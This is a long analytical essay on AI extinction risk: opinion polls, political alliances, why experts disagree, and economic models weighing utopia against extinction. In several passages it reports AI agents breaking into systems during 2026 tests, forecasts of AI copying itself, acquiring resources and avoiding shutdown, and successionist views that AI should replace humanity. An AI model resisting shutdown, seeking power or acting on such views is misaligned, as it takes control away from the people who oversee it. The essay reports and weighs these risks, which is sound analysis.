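When Quinnipiac asked Americans whether AI would do more harm or more good in people's day-to-day lives, 53% said harm and 34% said good. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports an earlier survey that asked about society and let people answer that AI does as much good as harm. About 52% chose that answer, 39% said more harm and 9% said more good. In Ipsos' *Comparing U.S. and global attitudes toward AI* (2026), 35% of Americans called AI's effect on society negative, 10% called it positive and most of the rest called it mixed. Pessimists outnumber optimists in all three surveys, but they are a majority only in Quinnipiac's, which did not offer a middle option.

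The share of people expecting AI to do harm in their daily lives had hardly changed since Quinnipiac's March poll, so the September warnings don't seem to have made people more pessimistic about daily life. They may still have made people more afraid of extinction.

Far more people expect AI to reduce jobs than expect to die from it. In the Gallup survey, 79% said AI would reduce the number of American jobs over the next ten years, up from 73% in 2025. Among adults under 30, the figure rose from 62% to 75%. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) also describes growing worry about job losses. The Gallup question covers only the direction of change, so someone who expects a small decline gives the same answer as someone who expects mass unemployment.

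CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), which surveyed 2,051 adults on 16–18 September, also found some optimism. People thought AI could lead to medical breakthroughs, and more workers expected it to make their own jobs easier than harder.

### How many people want to stop?

In late spring, months before the resignations, YouGov (2026) found that 65% of Americans thought AI was advancing too quickly and 1% too slowly. The September polls agree that most people want a slower pace, but they give very different figures for stopping:

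- Public First attached a reason to each option. In its American sample, 48% said AI was already good enough and favoured a pause to reduce the risks, while 31% wanted development to continue for its benefits.
- Quinnipiac offered four options. About 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until somebody could evaluate their safety, and 47% wanted them to slow down.
- CBS News found very few people who wanted to stop AI completely.

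These answers are compatible, because someone can want a temporary pause without wanting a complete stop, which sounds permanent. But a campaigner could cite the first poll to claim that half the country wants a moratorium, and an AI company could cite the last to claim that almost nobody does.

Support for safety rules looks firmer. About 86% of Quinnipiac's respondents would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development, and 9% opposed it. But the question didn't mention foreign competition, and most Americans in the CBS poll thought the United States had to develop AI faster than China. People who want a slower pace and a lead over China can have both only if China slows down too.

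### Europe and China

Public First asked the same questions in Britain, Canada, France, Germany and Spain. According to Irtafax's *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати* (2026), between 45.1% and 50.8% of people in each of the six countries wanted a pause, and 55–65% saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity. Attitudes to competition varied more. About 53% of Britons and Canadians would accept falling behind other countries in exchange for safer AI. The French were almost evenly split, with 42.6% willing to fall behind and 40.2% unwilling, according to Clubic's *Une majorité de Français voit un risque réel de destruction de l’humanité*. Half of French men were unwilling, compared with 31% of French women.

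In the same poll, about 49% of French respondents thought AI workers who warn of extinction mean what they say, and 25% suspected a marketing stunt.

Continental Europeans are less worried than Americans and Britons about what AI is doing now. *Europeans Are More Pragmatic About AI Than Their Prophets* (Dessewffy, 2026) reports a nine-country survey in which 50% of Americans and 46% of Britons said AI already harms society, compared with 35% of continental Europeans. In Germany, France, Poland, Italy and Hungary, 41–45% of people were neutral about AI's merits or didn't know. French voters can evidently be undecided about AI so far and still fear what it might become.

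People in China are much more positive about AI. In a 2024 Ipsos survey, 83% of Chinese respondents said AI products had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39% of Americans. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) shows the Chinese figure rose by 9 percentage points between 2022 and 2025, while Germany's rose by 12 and France's by 10. Ipsos's online sample in China is more urban and educated than the population, and some people may hesitate to criticise a technology their government promotes. I doubt these biases explain a gap of 44 points. But the survey question was about products, and none of the September polls above covered China, so this evidence doesn't show how many people there fear extinction.

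### Do warnings of extinction crowd out other worries?

Critics such as O'Sullivan argue that talk of extinction distracts from harms AI already causes. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested this in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (PNAS, 2025). They ran three online experiments with about 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, and registered their plans in advance so they couldn't pick a convenient analysis afterwards. Some participants read headlines about AI as a catastrophic risk, while others read about present harms, such as discrimination and misinformation, or about AI's benefits. The researchers then asked how worried participants were about various dangers.

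The headlines about catastrophe made participants more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms, which concerned them much more overall. In September, Quinnipiac similarly found that 52% of Americans were more worried about people using AI to do harm, while 33% were more worried about AI agents acting on their own.

This is good evidence against the idea that each reader has a fixed amount of worry to divide among risks. It is weaker evidence about newspapers and parliaments, which have limited space and time. A legislature that spends a year on superintelligence might neglect biased hiring software even if every voter cares about both. The experiments also measured concern rather than votes, and the poll of registered voters shows that concern can have little effect on how people vote.

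### An alliance across party lines

In 2023, 45% of American conservatives and 42% of liberals worried about AI ending humanity. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* now puts liberals at 61% and conservatives at 44%. The issue is becoming more partisan because liberals have grown more worried, while conservatives' views have barely changed. But in the Public First poll, the same share of Trump's 2024 voters and voters on the left, 17%, thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity.

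Politicians' views on AI don't divide neatly by party either. Bernie Sanders, the left-wing senator from Vermont, proposed a bill in September 2026 to ban the development of superintelligence. Steve Bannon, once Trump's chief strategist, also warns that AI threatens humanity. Their reasons differ. Sanders has spent much of his career attacking the power of billionaires, and in October 2025 his Senate staff published a report warning that automation could replace nearly 100 million American jobs in ten years. Bannon's programme *War Room* has long attacked transhumanism. Even if a ban passed, the two men would probably disagree about who should own the AI systems that remained legal.

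Bannon signed the Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025. Other signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck, Barack Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice, and Prince Harry. The statement calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in". That is a much stronger demand than the one in the 2023 statement on extinction risk, which only called reducing the risk a priority.

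The second condition would make opinion polls unusually important. None of the polls above shows strong public support for building superintelligence, so such a ban would have to continue for now. But the statement doesn't specify how much support would be enough or who would measure it. As the polls on a pause show, whoever wrote the question could greatly affect the answer.

Religious leaders tend to object instead on grounds of human dignity. Days after his election in May 2025, Pope Leo XIV told the cardinals that AI posed new challenges for the defence of human dignity, justice and labour. He had chosen his name partly after Leo XIII, who wrote about workers' rights during the industrial revolution. Even perfectly safe AI could threaten dignity, for instance if machines made every important decision and people had no useful work. The objection therefore applies to some versions of utopia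 as well as to catastrophe. Concerns about dignity and safety can also go together. For example, Paolo Benanti, a Franciscan friar who has advised the Vatican on AI, signed the Statement on Superintelligence.

Trump has taken the opposite side. On 14 September he called the extinction risk a hoax, Clubic reports, and rejected a ban, saying America should lead the race. Five days later he announced plans for an "AI Force", according to Irtafax. About 44% of his voters want a pause and 40% want development to continue, although nearly half also say the United States shouldn't fall behind even if staying ahead means taking risks. Trump's emphasis on the race fits these voters' views better than his claim that the danger is a hoax.

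### Using the companies' own words

Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, backed a slowdown in her annual speech that September. She argued that if the people developing the technology were clear about the danger, Europe should be too. This appeal to authority has some merit because the developers know their systems better than she does. The French AI company Mistral replied that OpenAI and Anthropic were exploiting recent safety incidents to promote rules that would stifle competition. Mistral also has a commercial interest in the debate because it sells rival models.

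In November 2026 Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco, as Claims Journal reported in *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development*. They cite company leaders' own warnings that AI could threaten humanity, and they want to block further development of the most advanced models under California's laws against unfair business practices.

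Those warnings would help show that the companies knew of a danger, but they don't show how large it is or that building the models is unlawful. The case also gives executives a reason to say less in public, which would be a loss for everyone else. While this case challenges companies for continuing to build the models, another lawsuit already accuses AI companies of breaking antitrust law by agreeing to slow down.

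### Do stories about AI decide the rules?

Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025), in *The Stories We Govern By*, argue that each vision of AI's future makes some rules seem natural and others unthinkable. They compare three texts:

- MIRI's *The problem* warns of extinction and favours central control, including an international "off switch" for AI development.
- Andreessen's manifesto promises abundance and treats regulation as the obstacle.
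- The research philosophy of DAIR, an institute founded by Timnit Gebru, focuses on present injustice. It wants affected communities to help decide what researchers build, and to be able to refuse harmful systems.

In their view all three are deterministic, because each treats the future as fixed unless people adopt its preferred remedy. This seems unfair to MIRI. A doctor who says a patient will die without surgery isn't a determinist, and MIRI thinks governments can choose to stop.

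President Biden's executive order of October 2023 only partly fits their account. It required companies to tell the government about any model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and to share the results of safety tests. Oldenburg and Papyshev say that this threshold equates computing power with danger and pushes aside harms to workers and society. The threshold does fit the fear of increasingly capable systems. But the order also directed officials to study AI's effects on jobs and to address discrimination in housing and criminal justice, both concerns of the third group. Its reporting requirements also fell far short of the halt that MIRI wants.

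Another, simpler explanation for the threshold is that a company can estimate the computing power needed to train a model in advance, whereas nobody can reliably measure how dangerous the model will be. Officials might therefore have chosen the threshold without believing that AI could cause human extinction. Trump's order of January 2025, which treats AI as a race for national leadership, fits the accelerationist vision better. Oldenburg and Papyshev acknowledge that they don't show how these ideas reach policymakers, so a resemblance between a manifesto and a law doesn't prove that one influenced the other.

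They would prefer governments to judge AI by its observable effects and adjust the rules as they learn. That makes sense for hiring software, where officials can find a bias and order a company to fix it. It works much less well for a permanent loss of control, because by the time anyone observed it, nobody could change the rules.

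## Which assumptions explain the disagreement?

Informed people can draw estimates of AI's risk from the same evidence that differ more than a hundredfold. Researchers who study the disagreement have found that it has less to do with present facts than with how people expect AI and the world to behave.

### A tool or an agent

Field (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts, mostly academics, for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* and found that their beliefs clustered. Those who thought future AIs would be tools without goals of their own also tended to think that catastrophic risks were overstated and that people could always turn off a misbehaving AI. Others saw AI as an agent that people might not be able to control. They expected advanced systems to develop drives towards self-preservation and control, and thought researchers should worry about catastrophe.

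The clusters overlap a good deal. About 77% of the experts agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that such risks were generally overstated, so at least about a fifth must have agreed with both.

Many of the experts hardly knew the arguments for the danger. Only 21% knew the idea of instrumental convergence (that most goals give an AI reasons to seek power) well or fairly well, and 63% had at most heard the term. According to the paper's abstract, only 21% had *heard* of it, which doesn't match these results. Experts who knew the idea better were less likely to call the risks overstated, but the correlation was only −0.23, so familiarity accounts for roughly 5% of the variation in people's answers.

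Field suggests that some scepticism comes from not knowing the research rather than from disagreeing with it. That may be true, but the correlation doesn't prove it. People who already fear AI have more reason to read about its dangers. About ten of the respondents were safety researchers, mostly from a fellowship that Field also attended, and they would naturally know the terms and worry about the risk. Knowing an argument also doesn't make it correct.

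An experiment in the same survey comes closer to testing cause and effect. Field randomly gave each person one of four short readings: three warnings about technology and an ordinary news article about AI. Opinions barely changed, whichever text people read. But only 87 people reached this part of the survey, about 22 per reading, so the experiment could have detected only a large effect. Reading one short passage is also a poor substitute for knowing a whole literature.

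### Eight weeks of argument

A much longer attempt at persuasion also changed little. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes a project that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in April and May 2023 as a follow-up to its 2022 tournament. The project brought together 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 people concerned about AI. Over eight weeks, the typical sceptic spent 80 hours on it and the typical concerned participant 31. They read background material, argued online and held video calls in which each had to summarise the other's view.

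By the end, each group could explain the other's arguments well. The sceptics' median estimate of the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 had risen from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned participants' median had fallen from 25% to 20%. Little of this small convergence came from the debate. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates, three said they did so because governments and the public had begun to take the risk seriously after the release of GPT-4.

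The definition of catastrophe was narrow, covering only extinction or a collapse that kept humanity below a million people or the world economy below $1 trillion a year for a million years. An AI ruling over a large surviving population wouldn't count, and one concerned participant gave a lower probability for that reason. But the groups still disagreed when the question was broader. The concerned group gave a 32% chance that AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100, while the sceptics gave 1%.

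Despite the gap between these numbers, both groups thought it about 90% likely that by 2100 AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields of mental work. But the concerned group's median date for AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. The concerned group gave a 40% chance that AI would cause extinction, a huge fall in population or widespread misery within the next thousand years, and the sceptics gave 30%. Much of the disagreement is therefore about timing, and so about whether society would have two decades to adapt or four centuries.

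Participants also looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and might change their minds. The best one for both groups was whether METR, or an organisation like it, would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. The answer would either worry the sceptics or reassure the concerned group, but on average it would narrow the gap between a typical pair only from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5.

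Most other questions mattered to only one side. News about alignment research would change the concerned group's views the most. Sceptics cared more about lethal new technologies and real examples of AI seeking power, because they gave little weight to theoretical arguments with many steps. The break-ins of 2026 are closer to the evidence sceptics wanted, but breaking into a computer doesn't show that an agent could keep running while people tried to shut it down.

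### How small differences multiply

Rosenberg and colleagues name four main differences between the groups:

- how soon AI will far surpass people
- how often AI systems will develop goals that could lead to extinction
- whether killing everyone would remain difficult
- how well society would respond.

Suppose a concerned forecaster puts the chance of the bad answer at 67% on each point, while a sceptic puts it at 18.6%. If all four have to go badly for a catastrophe to happen, their overall estimates are

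0.67⁴ ≈ 20% and 0.186⁴ ≈ 0.12%.

They differ by a factor of 3.6 on each of the four points and by almost 170 overall. If the sceptic fully accepted the other side's estimate on one point, the sceptic's overall estimate would rise only to 0.43%. The percentages for each point are invented, and real people wouldn't disagree equally on every point, but the arithmetic helps explain why winning one argument rarely changes anyone's conclusion.

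*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) similarly takes well-known experts' estimates of p(doom), the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe, and splits each into four probabilities that would produce it. The paper treats these four probabilities as rough guesses and doesn't say whose are right.

### Predictions, causes and unstated premises

Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, used language models to analyse what guests on the Lex Fridman Podcast had said about AI since 2018. The models divided each argument into premises about present facts, forecasts, causes, definitions and values. The study then compared thousands of pairs of arguments, one optimistic and one pessimistic, to find where they conflicted.

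On existential risk, 40% of the basic disagreements were about what causes what, 26% were about forecasts, 19% were about present facts and 11% were about values. On jobs, nearly half were about forecasts.

One of their examples pairs Yann LeCun, a leading AI researcher who thinks the dangers are overstated, with Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks nobody can guarantee control of superintelligence. Neither thinks extinction is acceptable. LeCun expects AI to improve gradually and thinks defences will keep up, as spam filters did with spam. In a different episode, Yampolskiy argues that people can recover from cybersecurity mistakes but not from an existential catastrophe. The past defences LeCun cites are therefore good evidence only if the early failures of AI are small enough to survive.

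Optimists and pessimists about jobs often don't contradict each other. The models labeled only 37% of the pairs on jobs as direct contradictions, compared with 82% of those on existential risk. Sam Altman and the investor Ray Dalio, for instance, both expect AI to eliminate jobs, but they disagree about whether the gains will spread without government action and whether it is enough for a change to be good on average.

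These findings come from a single podcast, whose guests talk a lot about technology. Values may also matter more than the 11% suggests. Speakers left about 42% of their value judgements unstated, so the models had to infer them. Two people who both call extinction unacceptable may still accept very different risks of it.

Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) looked for unstated premises in 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI. They found that many papers treat AI as an independent agent whose abilities keep growing, and that almost none discuss the chips, money and political conditions this growth would need. Many also assume that AI will become conscious or sentient. The researchers conclude that the futures described in these papers are closer to "wishful worries" than to plausible risks that policymakers should prioritise.

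The review's criticism of the papers is useful, but its conclusion goes too far. A paper that ignores chip supply has a gap in its argument, but that doesn't show that chips will run out. The main argument that AI could cause human extinction doesn't require AI to be conscious, and Carlsmith's version does discuss the cost of chip factories. The review also covered only journal articles found in September 2024. Much of the debate takes place in books and blogs, and the most relevant experiments came later.

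### The five claims compared

Morris (2026), in *VET*, classifies stories about AI by whether they are positive or negative, how capable AI is in them and how fast it advances. "Hype" and "Doom" both assume powerful, fast-moving AI, but differ in whether it turns out to be good or bad. That is a difference in conclusions, and it doesn't explain why people reach them.

In *The Three Main Doctrines on the Future of AI*, Amadori, Behrens and colleagues explain the disagreement by dividing people into three groups. They work at ControlAI and Conjecture, two organisations that warn about superintelligence. The first group expects the first country or company with superintelligence to dominate the world, and the second expects extinction. In their account, these two groups agree about AI's speed and power but disagree about whether anyone will be able to control it. The third group expects AI to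 take over much human work without overturning the political and economic order.

Morris counts Amodei's essay *Machines of Loving Grace* as hype, while Amadori and colleagues put it in the third group, alongside people who expect far less from AI. Neither scheme separates people by who they think should own the machines, so Marxist writers have no obvious place in either. The table below includes ownership.

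| Claim | Speed of progress | Does AI have its own goals? | Difficulty of alignment | Physical and social limits | Who controls the gains | Main evidence | What would change its holders' minds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI ends humanity or takes control | Fast | Yes, including goals nobody intended | Very hard, perhaps with only one chance | Weak against superintelligence | Possibly no human | Theory, experiments and the 2026 break-ins | Alignment methods that keep working as AI gets stronger |
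| AI brings utopia | Fast | Only those people give it, if training works | Solvable in time | Real, but they loosen within years | Companies first, then everyone | Past inventions, AlphaFold and AI's proofs | Very capable AI that hardly speeds up medicine, or that nobody can control |
| Automation ends capitalism | Fast enough to replace most workers | Usually assumed not | Rarely discussed | Ownership matters more than scarcity | Owners now, everyone after a political struggle | Marx's theory and economic history | Owners who go on making profits without workers |
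| The outcome depends on who holds power | Moderate or fast | Not necessary | Obedient AI is dangerous too | Political checks weaken as people lose leverage | A few companies or rulers, unless laws prevent it | The history of states and monopolies | Democracies that last after they stop needing people's work |
| Change is gradual | Fast in laboratories, slow elsewhere | Not a serious problem if people limit its power | Mostly ordinary engineering | Strong | Depends on policy, as with earlier technologies | Electricity and figures on how people use AI | Strong AGI in use within ten years |

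In the last column, the entry for gradual change is a test that Narayanan and Kapoor have accepted, and the entry for extinction follows from what the concerned forecasters said. The other three are inferences from each side's arguments. Some writers disagree with parts of their row.

### Changing one assumption at a time

Amodei's best case assumes that AI becomes extremely capable within a few years, that it does what people want, and that the benefits reach most people.

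**Control.** If an AI pursued goals that nobody intended and people couldn't correct it, that alone could turn the best case into a catastrophe, because the skills that would cure diseases could also help the AI take over. People who predict extinction and people who predict utopia therefore make mostly the same claims about technology.

Part of the disagreement is about who should own AI. If AI stays under control but a few companies keep the gains, the cures and cheap goods will still exist, and everyone else will depend on those companies to share them. A Marxist can accept Altman's whole forecast of abundance and reject only his view of who should own the AI. But ownership matters only if people control the AI, because a publicly owned superintelligence with the wrong goals would be as dangerous as a private one.

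**Goals.** If AI remains a tool with no goals, it will not take over on its own, but a ruler could still use it to seize power. Someone convinced that AI will never have goals therefore has reason to worry less about extinction, but not less about dictatorship.

Strong physical and social limits on what AI can do would delay its benefits more reliably than its dangers, because new drugs need clinical trials and cyberattacks don't. Such limits would also make it harder for AI to kill everyone, which is one reason sceptics' estimates of that risk are so low.

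**Speed.** The gradual view assumes that AI progress will be slow, at least outside the laboratory. Slow progress would delay both utopia and catastrophe and give people time to learn from small failures, but it wouldn't rule out gradual disempowerment. If the assumption is wrong, Narayanan and Kapoor would have to rely on their separate argument that people can limit what AI systems are able to do.

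The speed of AI progress probably matters most to what happens in the next ten years, because none of the dramatic outcomes can happen by then without rapid progress. Over the rest of the century, control matters more. The sceptics and the concerned forecasters gave almost the same chance of very capable AI by 2100, but their estimates of catastrophe differed by a factor of almost 170.

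## Is a chance of utopia worth a risk of extinction?

Two people can agree on every probability and still disagree about whether to build superintelligence. Suppose both think it has a 20% chance of killing everyone and an 80% chance of making everyone ten times richer. Whether that gamble is worth taking depends on how much better life would be with ten times the money, which no experiment on AI can measure.

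Economists measure how good an outcome is with a number called utility. As an illustration, set the utility of being dead at 0 and the utility of life today at 6. The gamble makes sense if the risk of extinction is below

1 − (utility of life now ÷ utility of life if AI goes well).

If utility rises with the logarithm of consumption, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount, about 0.7. A tenfold rise increases utility from 6 to 8.3, so the largest acceptable risk of extinction is 1 − 6/8.3, or about 28%.

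Extra consumption may lose its value faster than that. With a risk aversion of 2, utility is 7 − 1/*c*, where *c* is consumption as a multiple of today's. Doubling consumption brings utility to 6.5 and a tenfold rise brings it to 6.9, so the highest acceptable risk for a tenfold rise is 1 − 6/6.9, or about 13%. Utility can't exceed 7 however much consumption grows, so the acceptable risk never rises above about 14%. Someone with a risk aversion of 2 would therefore refuse a 20% risk that someone with the earlier attitude to money would accept.

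### Why longer lives change the answer

The Stanford economist Charles Jones analysed this choice in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023; journal version 2024). The 6 in the illustration comes from his work. Typical estimates value a year of life in the United States at about $250,000, roughly six times what the average person consumes in a year.

In Jones's simpler model, each year of running advanced AI makes the economy 10% larger but carries a 1% chance of extinction. As people get richer, a year of life becomes worth more relative to a year's consumption. They should stop the AI once a year of life is worth 10 times a year's consumption, because the expected loss from a 1% risk then equals the 10% gain. With logarithmic utility, this takes 40 years, by which time consumption has risen 55-fold and the total risk of extinction is about one in three. With a risk aversion of 2, extra consumption loses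 value faster, and people should stop after four and a half years, when they are 57% richer and have run a 4% risk. If the risk is 2% a year, they should never start. The model shows how sensitive the decision is to the risk and to how quickly extra consumption loses value, but it can't show how dangerous AI is, because Jones says he made up the 1% and 2%.

His second model has a single risk at the start, and AI can also halve the death rate, which would double life expectancy from 100 years to 200. These are the largest risks worth accepting:

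| Risk aversion | 10% growth | Unlimited wealth | 10% growth and longer lives | Unlimited wealth and longer lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 (almost logarithmic) | 35% | 93% | 57% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29.0% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% | 26.9% |

Without longer lives, the limits for a risk aversion of 2 are lower than in the illustration, because the economy in Jones's model grows by 2% a year even without AI. People who turn AI down therefore still get richer.

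With almost logarithmic utility, unlimited wealth raises the highest acceptable risk more than longer lives do. With a risk aversion of 2 or 3, longer lives raise it much more than money does, because extra years don't lose their value as extra money does. In the illustration, twice as many years at a utility of 6 are worth 12, so someone could accept a 50% risk of death for a doubled lifespan and no extra money. Jones's figures are lower partly because he gives less weight to years further in the future.

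Most people probably value extra years less than this. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, notes that few would accept a coin toss that either doubled their remaining life or killed them at once. AI might also lengthen lives by much less. The LEAP experts expect lives to be roughly a fifth longer by 2100 if progress is rapid. With that gain and a tenfold rise in consumption, the limit in the illustration would be about 28%.

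The answer also depends on how rich the person deciding is. Poorer people gain more from extra consumption and have less to lose, so Jones expects them to accept more risk. With a risk aversion of 2, someone who consumes half the American average could accept a 26% risk of extinction for a tenfold rise in consumption, twice the limit for the average American. Rich and poor people could therefore agree on how dangerous AI is and still disagree about whether to take the risk.

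### People who don't exist yet

Jones treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as equivalent to the certain death of 10% of the population, because each person's chance of dying is the same in both cases. He acknowledges that many people would consider the risk of extinction much worse. One reason is that survivors can have children and rebuild, whereas extinction also prevents later generations from existing.

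Counting future people doesn't automatically make the gamble worse, since they would share in the benefits if it succeeded. In Jones's simpler model, a larger population multiplies the gains and losses equally, so it doesn't change the decision. But future people matter a great deal if it is possible to build the same technology more safely later, because they would lose very little from the delay but would never exist if humanity went extinct.

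In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) applied this reasoning to space settlement. He estimated that our local supercluster of galaxies has about 10¹³ stars and supposed that each could support 10 billion people. Every second of delay in settling them would then lose more than 10 trillion potential lives. He still concluded that reducing the risk of extinction matters more than speed, because galaxies last for billions of years. If a civilisation could last one billion years, a delay of 10 million years would take up 1% of its future, the same expected loss as a 1% chance of extinction. A utilitarian who wants to maximise total wellbeing should therefore accept a delay of more than 10 million years to reduce the risk of extinction by one percentage point.

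Many people reject the premise that failing to create a happy person is a loss comparable to a death. For those who accept it, the argument doesn't depend on humanity settling other galaxies. Even if humanity would otherwise last only another 1,000 years, future people would lose only about 1% of that time to a ten-year delay.

Jones found an apparent exception. When he gives the future more weight, the acceptable risk for unlimited wealth falls from 7.1% to 3.1%, again with a risk aversion of 2. But if AI also halves the death rate, the acceptable risk rises from about 30% to 91%, because every later generation would live longer too. This result compares AI now with a world in which the death rate never falls. If ordinary medicine, or a safer AI built a century later, could also lengthen lives, someone who cared about the distant future would have good reason to wait.

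### People who can't wait

Waiting is much harder to justify to someone who is dying. Bostrom noted in 2003 that anyone who cares mainly about existing people must weigh speed against safety. In 2026 he worked out what would be best for people now alive. About 170,000 of them die every day, so he compares humanity to a patient with a fatal heart condition who is considering dangerous surgery.

His first calculation assumes that people have 40 years left on average. If superintelligence gave everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, they could expect about 1,400 more years. Launching it now rather than never would lengthen the average life if the risk of extinction, *x*, satisfied

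(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which means any risk below about 97%. This limit depends on counting a year in the distant future as much as next year. If people value each year 3% less than the one before, a rate Bostrom uses elsewhere in the paper, the same comparison gives about 44%. If AI added only 20 years, the limit without discounting would be 33%.

Most of Bostrom's paper asks how long to wait while safety research reduces the risk, and he doesn't recommend a 97% gamble. Suppose the risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth of its current level each year. Under his basic formula, the best delay is about eight months. If the risk starts at 50% and falls at the same rate, the best delay is about nine years, when the risk is down to 19%.

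A delay of eight months is probably far too short, even for someone who cares only about people alive today. The formula gives everyone a 2.5% chance of dying each year, which would mean about 200 million deaths in the first year. The actual figure is about 62 million a year (170,000 a day), or 0.8% of the population. The formula overstates early deaths because most people are still far from old age. Using 0.8% instead raises the recommended delay to about 11 years, or slightly less because today's population is ageing. Waiting that long would be worthwhile only if safety research kept making progress, because a delay that didn't reduce the risk would only lead to more deaths.

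People's interests also conflict. Bostrom notes that the old, the sick and the poor gain most from an early launch, while a healthy child has time to wait for better odds. A policy that gave priority to the worst-off would therefore tend to favour launching earlier. But an 85-year-old who loves a grandchild might put the child's safety ahead of a chance to live longer.

Bostrom left the interests of later generations out of the calculation. In the online post introducing *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he stressed that choosing the best date all things considered would require weighing other important factors. His two papers therefore don't contradict each other, but anyone who values both existing and future people has to decide how much weight to give each group.

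### Would AI heirs make up for it?

The calculations so far give extinction a value of zero. Successionists think AI could be a worthy heir to humanity, so to them a world without people might still be good. According to Jacobin's *Can Humanity Survive AI?* (2024), Richard Sutton, a pioneer of training AI through rewards, said AI could displace humans and "we should not resist succession". The Google co-founder Larry Page reportedly called efforts to prevent extinction by AI "speciesist", meaning that they unfairly favour one species.

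This view can change the decision. If someone with a risk aversion of 2 values a world of AI heirs at 3, half as much as life today, the extinction risk they would accept for tenfold wealth rises from 13% to 23%. If they value that world at 6 or more, they would accept any risk of extinction. The argument about wasted galaxies also weakens, because AI minds could settle the stars and live good lives there.

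Dan Hendrycks warned in *Suicidal Compassion* (2026), published the day after Jacob Coxon's resignation, that utilitarians at AI companies imagine a cosmos full of blissful AIs and might risk human extinction to create it. Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, which published the 2023 statement on extinction. At least one utilitarian philosopher, Torbjörn Tännsjö, holds a view like this. *Can human extinction due to AI be justified as good*, an online discussion, quotes him as writing that we should embrace a universe "populated by blissful robots".

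Utilitarians don't have to agree with Tännsjö. In *Utilitarianism / Extinction / EA's*, a forum discussion of Hendrycks's article, one commenter points out that AIs might have no feelings, or might suffer. Another argues that successionists still need to solve alignment, because a misaligned superintelligence would pursue goals that might have nothing to do with anyone's wellbeing. This seems the strongest practical reply to successionism, since it means that someone who wants happy AI heirs should be nearly as worried about careless development as someone who wants humans to survive.

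The commenters also object to Hendrycks's method. One says Hendrycks rejects impartial utilitarianism, which counts everyone's wellbeing equally, mainly because he dislikes its conclusions, and adds that slave owners would have disliked them too. But someone can count AI wellbeing equally and still oppose killing eight billion people to make room for it. The risk of extinction is also harder to justify if both can flourish, as in a compromise that the discussion of Tännsjö attributes to Bostrom and Carl Shulman, which would give 99.99% of the reachable universe to blissful minds and leave 0.01% for humans and their descendants.

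### Who may accept the risk for everyone?

A heart patient decides whether to have the operation, but with superintelligence a few companies could decide for everyone, including people who would refuse. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström objects to this in *Full speed ahead!*, a reply to Bostrom and Amodei. He thinks developers should first have the informed consent of a solid majority of the world's population. He doesn't ask for unanimity, because that would amount to a ban.

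Häggström also doubts that most people want what Bostrom's calculation assumes. If they were asked to accept even a 1% chance that AI would kill everyone in 2030 in return for a life of 1,000 years, he expects they would think the question was crazy. That is a guess, and the polls in the United States and Europe didn't cover such a trade. They do show that many people want AI development to slow down, so companies can't assume that the public has agreed.

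A supporter of speed could reply that people with terminal cancer haven't consented to a delay. This is a serious objection, because a healthy majority could vote to delay a cure that a dying minority needs. But medical ethics normally forbids doctors to endanger unwilling people to save others, however many they might save. A global vote would make the decision more legitimate but wouldn't meet that standard. If 60% of people voted to take the risk, they would still impose it on more than three billion others who hadn't agreed to it.

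Even someone who cares only about results has a reason not to leave the choice to developers, who may accept more risk than is good for humanity. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, which Bostrom attributes to Binder (2021), finds that a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity. But the model also implies that selfish people who value their own survival should accept a higher risk, because they ignore what later generations would lose. A chief executive who expected a fortune as well as a longer life would have even more reason to proceed.

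### Does slowing down avoid the choice?

Slowing down also puts lives at risk, but the harm from a short delay is small compared with the danger of extinction. If superintelligence could prevent every death from the day it arrived, a year's delay would lead to 62 million preventable deaths. For people alive today, the delay would still be worth it if it reduced the risk of extinction by about one percentage point. Amodei wants companies to wait 60–90 days before using a new model to build its successor. On the same assumption, that wait would lead to at most 10–15 million deaths, or under 0.2% of humanity. The actual number would be much lower, because new treatments need trials and take time to reach patients.

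The timing of a pause matters as well as its length. Bostrom expects safety research to progress fastest once researchers can study the system they plan to release. He suggests moving quickly until that system exists, then pausing for months or a few years before deploying it, which he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Houlden (2024) extended Jones's model and, after correcting an error in 2025, also found that a pause was the best choice in some cases. But Bostrom's plan works only if developers can keep the finished system contained while they study it. Several of the break-ins in 2026 happened during tests, so some of the danger may come before deployment.

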